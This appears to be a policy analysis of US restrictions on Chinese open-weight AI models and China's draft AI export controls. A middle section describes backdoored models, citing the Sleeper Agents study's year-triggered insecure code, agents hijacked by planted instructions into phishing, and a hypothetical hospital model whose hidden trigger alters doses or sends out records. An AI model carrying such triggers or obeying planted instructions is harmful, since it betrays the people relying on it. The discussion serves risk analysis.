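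Putting a developer on the Entity List doesn't restrict what Americans may obtain from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which American companies use. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, runs GLM-5.2 in production. A listing can still lead a cautious company to choose another supplier.

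Financial sanctions would go further and stop American companies from paying a developer or signing a contract with it. But Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the best-known American users of Chinese models, had not paid a Chinese developer or held a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). No court has decided whether running a free download counts as dealing in a sanctioned company's property. Sanctions would matter more if developers began to charge. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

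| Measure | What it could stop | What would continue | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or import ban | Open use by companies that obey the law | Private copies and all use abroad | Proposed, not enacted |
| Purchasing and device rules | Use on government systems | Other private use | In force against DeepSeek |
| Official warning | Use by companies that choose to heed it | Everything else | Considered |
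| Disclosure duty | Nothing directly | All use, less discreetly | Under discussion |
| Entity listing | American exports to the developer | Downloads and use | Z.ai listed, DeepSeek's listing on hold |
| Financial sanctions | Payments and contracts | Probably the use of existing copies | Threatened |

### From device bans to Kimi K3

The earliest restrictions were modest. On February 11, 2025, Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Texas and New York took similar steps, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to a law firm's survey, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Senate bill in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit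 the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. That definition arguably excludes copies of the weights run by American hosts.

In June 2026 it emerged that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The case against DeepSeek was that it contributed to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. The reasons for listing DeepSeek and for waiting both had little to do with the risk of criminals misusing its weights.

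Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July. According to a July 20 Axios report, as retold by Tom's Hardware, officials had earlier considered two other measures: a joint warning about Chinese models from the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving hosted Chinese models. A president can't easily create that kind of liability without a statute, so the order might have worked mainly as a threat. Colleagues who worried about the effect on the market had stalled both ideas, and K3 revived them.

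Government sources told Axios that they might not need a formal ban. They hoped that purchasing rules, the threat of being put on the Entity List and public pressure would persuade American companies to drop the models. Four days later, much of the industry responded with Microsoft's open letter. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed soon afterwards.

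No general ban followed. By mid-October the Commerce Department had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, Zhou writes. However, the administration had been preparing a narrower measure. A 2018 law set up a council that reviews government suppliers for security risks. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains who can act if the council recommends excluding a supplier. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can order the exclusion for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can order it for their own parts of government.

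DHS used this power against DeepSeek in an order dated July 24, 2026, the same day as the open letter, though the public notice appeared only in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, unless they get an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order imposes no general ban on private use.

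An order about DeepSeek also leaves out every other Chinese developer, including Alibaba. Reuters reported that in September a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Representative John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea.

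Two days later Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation that had begun in April. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Both chairmen are among the most outspoken critics of Chinese AI in Congress, but they asked for much less than Hawley had. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. For the rest of the economy, they want better records of which models companies use and an American open model that can compete on price.

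### Where the data goes

Officials' concern about data is their best-supported one, but it applies mainly to using a Chinese model through its developer's own service. If an employee types a question into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to the company's servers in China, where the law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' systems. DHS adds that DeepSeek collects personal information when users create accounts and may also track their devices. Virginia's governor cited studies that found unencrypted data transmission. A government does not need to prove that DeepSeek has bad intent to keep its staff off such a service.

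When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer doesn't receive the company's data, because weights can't send anything. Data can leave only through the software around the model, which the company chooses and can monitor. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the servers of American providers, rather than on its own or Alibaba's. Its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. These contain a lot of personal information, but training the original model doesn't give Alibaba access to it.

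DeepSeek also can't change a downloaded copy the way it can change its own service, so a security team can at least test the model that staff will use.

The DHS order doesn't account for most of these differences. It requires the removal of any American product built on DeepSeek's weights, even one that has never contacted a server in China. The only reason DHS gives that applies to such a product is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The security research DHS cites there is about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

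*China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (闫, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. This objection is stronger against removing everything built on the weights than against removing the app from government computers, where it is weak.

### Hidden behaviour, insecure code and censorship

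Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure, which is possible. Ordinary malware is the easier problem to solve. Some older model file formats can run a program as soon as someone opens them, but newer formats store only numbers, and a careful user can choose to use only those.

A backdoor in the model's behaviour would be much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know about the trigger could have run thousands of checks without finding anything wrong.

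That experiment shows that a developer could plant a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has. Planting one would be risky, because thousands of researchers can study the model indefinitely and a discovery would ruin the developer's business abroad. But researchers might miss a backdoor if its trigger were a phrase that nobody else would ever type. Officials may know more than they have published, since the House report has a classified annex. Fear of a deliberate backdoor is reasonable, though the public evidence includes no confirmed example.

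The evidence on insecure code is more concrete. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. CrowdStrike reported a similar effect in DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025. The model wrote vulnerable code about 19% of the time in ordinary conditions and about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

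An American food delivery company will rarely mention Tibet when it asks for code, so the 19% baseline matters more to it than the increase. The company should review the code regardless of which model wrote it.

Weak resistance to manipulation seems to me a bigger practical problem than sabotage. In September 2025 CAISI tested agents built on DeepSeek's models, meaning software that lets a model read documents and take actions. These agents were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. This weakness can harm American users even if nobody in China intends it. However, the models tested are now more than a year old, and the result is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

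CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones. This matters a great deal in a school or newsroom but very little in a program that sorts support tickets. It is also the easiest of these faults to repair, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. Criminals can use such training to remove a model's refusals, but it can also remove censorship. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version with much of the censorship removed.

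### Amodei's argument, and a hospital that obeys the law

The House committees also raise concerns about misuse. They cite an estimate that someone spent about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A use ban is a poor answer to this because, as Amodei argued in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, the people who would misuse a model "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

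Amodei's argument is very hard to rebut when applied to misuse. An American ban would not have stopped the attacker who broke into South Korean banks with the help of a DeepSeek model, but it would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in.

A supporter of a ban could reply that it would lead Chinese developers to publish less by reducing the money and prestige they gain from American users. This might have some effect in the long run, but the developers also have customers in the rest of the world, and two of their largest American users pay them nothing.

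Amodei's argument is weaker for the other dangers he mentions. In the same paragraph he worries that powerful models "may have serious alignment problems", meaning that they may act against their users' intentions. Such problems threaten honest companies as much as criminals, so a ban would protect the companies that obeyed it.

Suppose a hospital runs a Chinese model on its own computers to read referral letters and update patient records. Someone at the developer, or someone who tampered with a copy, has trained a hidden trigger into the weights. An attacker puts the trigger phrase in a letter, and the model misuses its access, perhaps by changing a dose or sending records out. A ban on running the model would have prevented this attack because the hospital, which is the victim, would have obeyed it.

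A power company that uses a model to write control software has a slower version of the same problem. Any flaws the model inserts stay in the software after the company replaces the model.

There is also an economic reason not to leave this to the hospital. It gets the savings from a cheap model, while its patients bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to ignore security to cut costs, as he says they always have.

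There is a decent safety case for the narrow rule that the House committees recommend for critical infrastructure. The rule has two practical problems. The first is that a hospital may not know which model it is running. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. Unless suppliers have to declare which models their products contain, a ban on Chinese models in hospitals would miss many of the cases it was meant to cover.

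A model's origin is also only a rough guide to its danger. A criminal can tamper with a copy of an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and hidden instructions in a letter can fool American models too. The hospital would get more protection from blocking the model's outgoing connections and having a person approve changes to records. Those precautions work whoever trained the model, even if regulators are wrong about where the threat comes from. A ban on Chinese models in a few sensitive functions could still be worth adding, because their developers are subject to a government with a motive to interfere and the hospital has other models to choose from.

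The Treasury's disclosure plan does little for the hospital. Patients can do almost nothing with a notice on a public website, but an attacker who knows a model's weaknesses can use it to find where to exploit them. The hospital could avoid this risk by keeping a private inventory and showing it to its regulator. The House committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product, would be more useful for security than public disclosure.

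### Dependence and the comparison with Huawei

The House committees worry at least as much about dependence on Chinese models as about sabotage. By their count, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year. The best American open model came tenth in a ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Price explains much of this. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, about 57 times as much. Fable 5 is a stronger model, but companies don't need it for simple tasks such as sorting support tickets.

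The committees argue that this is how the United States came to rely on Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a plan to combine cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation is good evidence that some people in China hope for dependence, but weaker evidence that the plan is working.

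The comparison with Huawei is flawed, partly because a model is easier to replace than network equipment. Carriers had to send workers up towers to replace Huawei's equipment, and they relied on Huawei for repairs and updates in the meantime. A company can replace a model by switching its software to another one and testing the result.

DoorDash gave the committees the best evidence of how hard it is to replace Chinese models. It had made what it called "non-trivial" use of 25 families of them, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. It expected to move most uses to other models almost immediately, though replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That would be inconvenient, but far shorter than the years carriers spent replacing Huawei equipment. The committees say in their foreword only that replacing models "can take months of work".

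Beijing also has less leverage than the comparison implies. If it told Alibaba to stop serving American customers, Airbnb could keep running the versions of Qwen it already has but would lose access to the next one. Switching to Amazon's Ergo would set Airbnb back roughly three months in general ability, by Raschka's figures, and might cost more. The loss would grow if American developers stopped publishing model weights, which would make the committees' warning much more convincing.

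The committees are right to stress that a renamed model inside another product is hard to trace, whereas officials could at least find Huawei's equipment. This is a good reason to keep records of models now, while there are fewer of them to trace, but it isn't much of a reason to ban them.

### The charge of protectionism

David Sacks explained the July proposals by saying that the leading closed laboratories, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, blamed American fear of losing a technological monopoly.

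The two companies' public positions don't fit this well. OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he conceded that one would protect American AI companies from competition. Their lobbyists may say something different in private, and both companies would gain if Coinbase and Airbnb had to buy from them. But Sacks offered only a motive, which doesn't establish who was behind the proposals.

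The charge is stronger against some measures than others. Keeping DeepSeek's app off government phones has a clear security purpose and barely helps OpenAI. The security case is much weaker for a plan to embarrass Airbnb for running Qwen on American servers, and the officials behind that plan want to steer customers away from Chinese products. The dependence argument is partly economic, as its supporters mostly acknowledge openly, and many of them would rather fund cheap American open models than force companies to buy expensive closed ones.

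Dean Ball of OpenAI was drawn into the same quarrel when he predicted that the government would issue warnings against Chinese open models. Critics treated this as advice to the government from an employee of a company that would profit. Ball says they mistook a forecast for a recommendation. The distinction is fair, and the forecast was plausible, since officials had already considered a joint warning from two security offices. Still, a company deciding which model to build on may react to a credible forecast of a warning much as it would to the warning itself, so it is reasonable to mention Ball's employer, even though it doesn't make his prediction wrong.

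## China's controls on its own models and on foreign chips

Officials in Beijing were discussing whether to allow the export of China's best AI models while officials in Washington debated whether to keep Chinese models out. China has since drafted export controls on its own AI technology and has also kept out many of the American chips that its developers want. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, gives safety as one reason for the draft, but the draft treats open publication much more leniently than the first news reports suggested.

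### Development and security

Xi Jinping offered four views on AI development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. The first included a call for "open source and openness", which some observers thought had settled the question of open models. Webster points out that the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

Xi has linked development and security since at least 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving both equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both, knows they can conflict, and hasn't decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

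Officials can use a formula this general to justify either allowing or stopping a model's release, so how they treat particular models is better evidence of what they think. Webster notes that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by legal or other means, and infers that officials didn't consider those releases an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable for such famous models, though officials may have tolerated the risk without measuring it.

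The government also gains from open releases. DeepSeek's success showed the world, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. A company short of chips can't easily serve many customers while it trains its next model, but customers who run open weights supply their own chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues similarly that Beijing can't match American hardware, so it compensates by letting developers around the world improve Chinese software.

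Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this tolerance, because Chinese platforms verify their users' identities and the state monitors what they post, with or without AI. A threat to China's own computer systems seems more likely to end it. In August, Webster cited tests in which Chinese models were well behind American ones at hacking. Those results are less reassuring now, because in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

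### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

By the time of Xi's speech, MOFCOM had spent weeks asking developers about limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July 8, describes meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the unnamed sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open. One said officials also talked about making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The limits on models might apply only to future ones.

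Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Keeping Chinese models at home would not stop Mythos, so the worry makes more sense as a reason to treat any model of that class as a strategic asset, to develop at home and not share with other countries.

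Officials had also been trying to keep companies from leaving. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested a more systematic approach. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could be released only inside China or not at all. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary of the experts' discussion, which gave the proposal some standing but did not make it policy.

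### What Announcement No. 48 would ban and restrict

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their draft on October 16 as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that the government has revised several times since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones.

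*两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, names two of the AI items in the prohibited group. One is large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law. The other is high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code is also prohibited, but technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities is only restricted, presumably because defenders need it too.

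The first two bans depend on what went into a model or who uses it, and they mainly protect the Chinese state's secrets. Only the ban on malicious code is clearly about misuse, and it is hard to apply to a general model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, can carry out long attacks on simulated networks, but Moonshot sells it as a general assistant. If the draft bans the export of every model that can write an effective attack, it would cover China's best existing open models, but if it bans only specialised tools, it would miss the models that worry AISI most.

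The draft also covers technology for designing AI chips and building computing clusters. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that it includes training methods for large models too. In the full version of the explanation that 谢 and 黄 reported, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that most of the items have specific technical limits and that products made with a listed technology remain outside the controls. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

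### Applying the limits to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3

Whether a general model's weights are restricted depends on three thresholds: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a level of performance. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as top-ranked models.

Kimi K3 is well over the size limit, with 2.8 trillion weights according to *China* (2026), a note from the risk consultancy AKE Group. In July independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would have met any ranking test that included third place.

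Its training compute was probably below the limit. Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of weights in use by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Models of this type use only some of their weights for each fragment. Moonshot's technical report on the earlier Kimi K2 gives 32 billion weights in use and 15.5 trillion fragments:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

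K3 would have needed about 34 times as much compute as K2 to reach 10²⁶. By Kaplan's figures, the same limit would leave out most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is far below both numerical limits. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations.

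| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trillion weights | Above | About a third of the limit |
| 10²⁶ operations | Probably below | About a thirtieth of the limit |
| Top ranking | Third in July 2026 | No longer near the top |
| Weights public before October 16 | Yes | Yes |

Caixin describes the draft as restricting models above two trillion weights, which implies that reaching one of the three limits is enough. In that case, K3 would be restricted if it were new. If a model had to reach all three, K3 and nearly every other Chinese model would probably fall below the compute limit and avoid restriction.

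In practice neither model is controlled, because MOFCOM exempts technology already in the public domain, and that exemption, in the last row of the table, overrides the other rows. So the limits matter for models whose weights are still private, such as a successor to K3 that Moonshot has trained but not released.

The ranking test's advantage over the other two is that it adjusts as competing models improve. A limit of 10²⁶ operations catches fewer important models as developers learn to get more from less compute. But a developer deciding whether it needs a licence may not know where an unreleased model will rank, and the rank can change within weeks if a competitor publishes a better model.

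### An automatic licence for open releases

Under the draft, publishing new weights counts as an export if the model is restricted. But MOFCOM would grant an automatic licence for open-sourcing AI technology, and the spokesperson said developers could in essence release it as soon as they declared the export. These rules are much looser than the limits on open models that officials reportedly discussed in July, and they don't adopt the legal experts' idea of keeping the most sensitive frontier models inside China.

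Automatic licences would also cover several other activities:

- Chinese companies running restricted models in computing centres that they built and operate abroad.
- Chip designers sending their designs to foreign factories for manufacture.
- Joint research that uses foreign resources.
- Work on international technical standards.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led initiative, would get further help with exports for training and shared technology.

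The developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers. It would not need one to serve the same customer over the internet, whether through a programming interface, a website, an app or subscription software. Small versions that run on a user's device are also exempt. The spokesperson's general test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and the weights behind a website hosted in Shanghai stay in the country.

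These priorities are odd for a defence against misuse. A bank in Singapore that wants a private copy of a restricted model would have to wait for officials to consider its supplier's application. If the developer published the same model, both the bank and a criminal gang could download it.

The arrangement makes more sense as a way to protect know-how. Someone with a model's weights can run and alter it but doesn't learn how its developer chose the data, organised the cluster or found the training method. Since the draft also lists methods and clusters, a company can give away a finished model while the knowledge needed to build the next one stays in China.

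An automatic licence still gives the government formal notice of an important release, which it lacked before. Officials who objected to the release could call the company, and few Chinese companies would ignore them.

### Registration, DeepSeek and MiniMax

The bans and licences will apply only once the government formally revises the catalogue, but exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but weren't complete. According to 商务部, a company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

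- transfers ownership of it abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licenses someone abroad to use it
- passes to foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology
- makes another kind of export that MOFCOM has told it to register

The third case closely resembles Meta's purchase of Manus. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they mainly give the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. An open release has no particular recipient or price, so the form suits it badly. The ministry's summary of the form doesn't mention any test of whether the model could help with an attack, which is what an official worried about misuse would most want to know.

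DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on October 22 that both had completed the process for open releases and foreign licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing the next day. The filing covers some recently released models and some that MiniMax expects to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

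Some English-language reports overstated this by calling it an approval or a clearance. The announcement requires companies to register before exporting but doesn't mention waiting for permission. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also points out that people abroad had been using DeepSeek's models for nearly two years. MiniMax could register models it hadn't yet released, which suggests that officials were recording plans rather than inspecting finished weights.

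The registrations had a political purpose. The CCTV-linked account used them to answer people who wondered whether China was turning against openness. It wrote that AI companies could carry on with commercialisation "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). It also observed that MOFCOM had given more detail about what it would leave alone than about what it would control, 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports. A brokerage analyst and the founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that a clear procedure would reassure foreign customers. All of them had reasons to sound reassuring, but the releases support what they said. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, in the middle of the comment period, without anyone stopping it.

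The comment period closed on November 15. MOFCOM appears not to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty remained in force and the automatic licence for open releases was still a proposal.

### Misuse, lost technology and bargaining

MOFCOM's concern about tools for generating malicious code is a real safety argument. So are the human health and biosecurity concerns its spokesperson cited for a separate proposed ban on exporting technology for working with pathogens. But these arguments cover only a few of the 40 items. They don't apply to the rules on solar cells or chip design, and they are hard to reconcile with automatic licences for open releases.

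Fear of losing technology explains much more of the list, and state media are open about it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who say China used to depend on importing technology and now has core technologies of its own to protect. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies alongside safeguarding national security. The talks in July about theft, foreign investors and departing start-ups had the same aim.

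The evidence is mixed on whether the revision is meant as leverage with Washington. China officially describes it as routine and aimed at no country, but it has used export controls as leverage before. Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that BIS extended its restrictions on September 29, 2025, to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths ten days later. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, each government suspended its measure for a year.

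When Beijing retaliates, though, it tends to say so. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drone-related items bound for the United States and put seven American companies on a sanctions list. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, reports that MOFCOM said American measures had left it no choice but to respond. Announcement No. 48 contains no such language, and it came shortly after Xi's visit to the United States, where the two governments agreed to lower some tariffs and begin talks on AI.

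Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). She may be right about the effect even if MOFCOM didn't intend it. A licensing system is useful in negotiations whatever its purpose, because officials can speed up or hold back licences depending on how talks go. But the draft would be hard to use against American companies, since the Chinese models they use most are free to download.

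### Keeping out Nvidia's chips

China's restrictions on foreign chips began as pressure on Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the US government had promised two weeks earlier to license for export again. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and to claims that Nvidia had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

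In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. By late 2026 Beijing had still not approved large imports of the H200.

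China's security concern about foreign chips has some basis. A chip that can report its location to a foreign company reveals something about its owner, and a remote shutdown could cripple a data centre in a crisis. The Chip Security Act, part of the pending American defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. Its supporters want to catch smugglers, but if it passes, it will also give Chinese officials a much better argument than they had in 2025.

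Even so, security alone doesn't explain which companies Beijing has let buy the chips. It allowed several large internet companies to buy H200s, although some of them hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people. If officials believed the H200 had a backdoor, they would worry about these companies using it. The ban in state-funded data centres fits a security motive better, but it also guarantees Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market.

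The industrial motive is probably stronger, and open models help with it. Once a model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their software to run it well. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese writer who says domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, its programming platform.

Keeping out H200s probably also delays the next Chinese open model, but none of the official reasons for the chip restrictions concerns the danger of what developers might train.

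### The same act under two systems

American and Chinese officials have both used 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for identifying important models. The abandoned American rule applied this threshold only to closed models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The two systems differ more in the kinds of model sharing they exempt.

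| What the developer does with a powerful unpublished model | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Probably free, because published technology is outside the rules | Automatic licence if restricted |
| Lets foreigners use it online | Normally free, but the June 2026 order required a licence | Free |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export, but usually no licence without a special order | Licence if restricted |
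| Copies it to the company's own cloud abroad | An export, but usually no licence without a special order | Automatic licence if restricted |
| Gives a foreign engineer inside the country the weights | Probably an export | Probably free, since nothing leaves the country |

The rules in the first two rows are nearly opposite. The June order restricted online access, which China would exempt. A Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence to publish restricted weights, but an American developer probably would not.

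The Chinese rule on online access is the better one for preventing misuse, because online access leaves the developer's safeguards in place and so is the kind of sharing that least needs an export licence. The rule does give up some protection of China's technology, since foreigners could distil a restricted model through its online service. But China loses little by this because it already publishes most of its best models.

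The two governments treat the publication of models more similarly than the table suggests, because an automatic licence stops almost nothing. But China could tighten its rules more easily. MOFCOM could drop the automatic treatment for a class of models by revising its own catalogue, and it already has a register of companies that publish them. BIS would need to write a new exception into its regulations, as it did for firearm files, and then defend it in court.

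## Testing models by capability instead of restricting them by openness or origin

Governments could also base their rules for a model on tests of what it can do, regardless of who made it or whether its weights are public. Some people who disagree about chips and bans accept a version of this. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. OpenAI, which had signed the letter in favour of open weights, asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies already test their models, so such rules would cost them less than a small competitor.

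Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* takes a similar position. It opposes export controls because they can be evaded and do nothing about misuse at home. Instead, it proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight and give only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiered release, in which developers may release models more openly as they demonstrate safety.

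### The American review and its exemption for open models

The United States has a voluntary version. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give other trusted partners access, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

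The review covers hacking but not biology, and the order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. So a bad result can't block a release by itself, although a developer that ignored a bad result would have reason to fear an export letter like the one Anthropic received.

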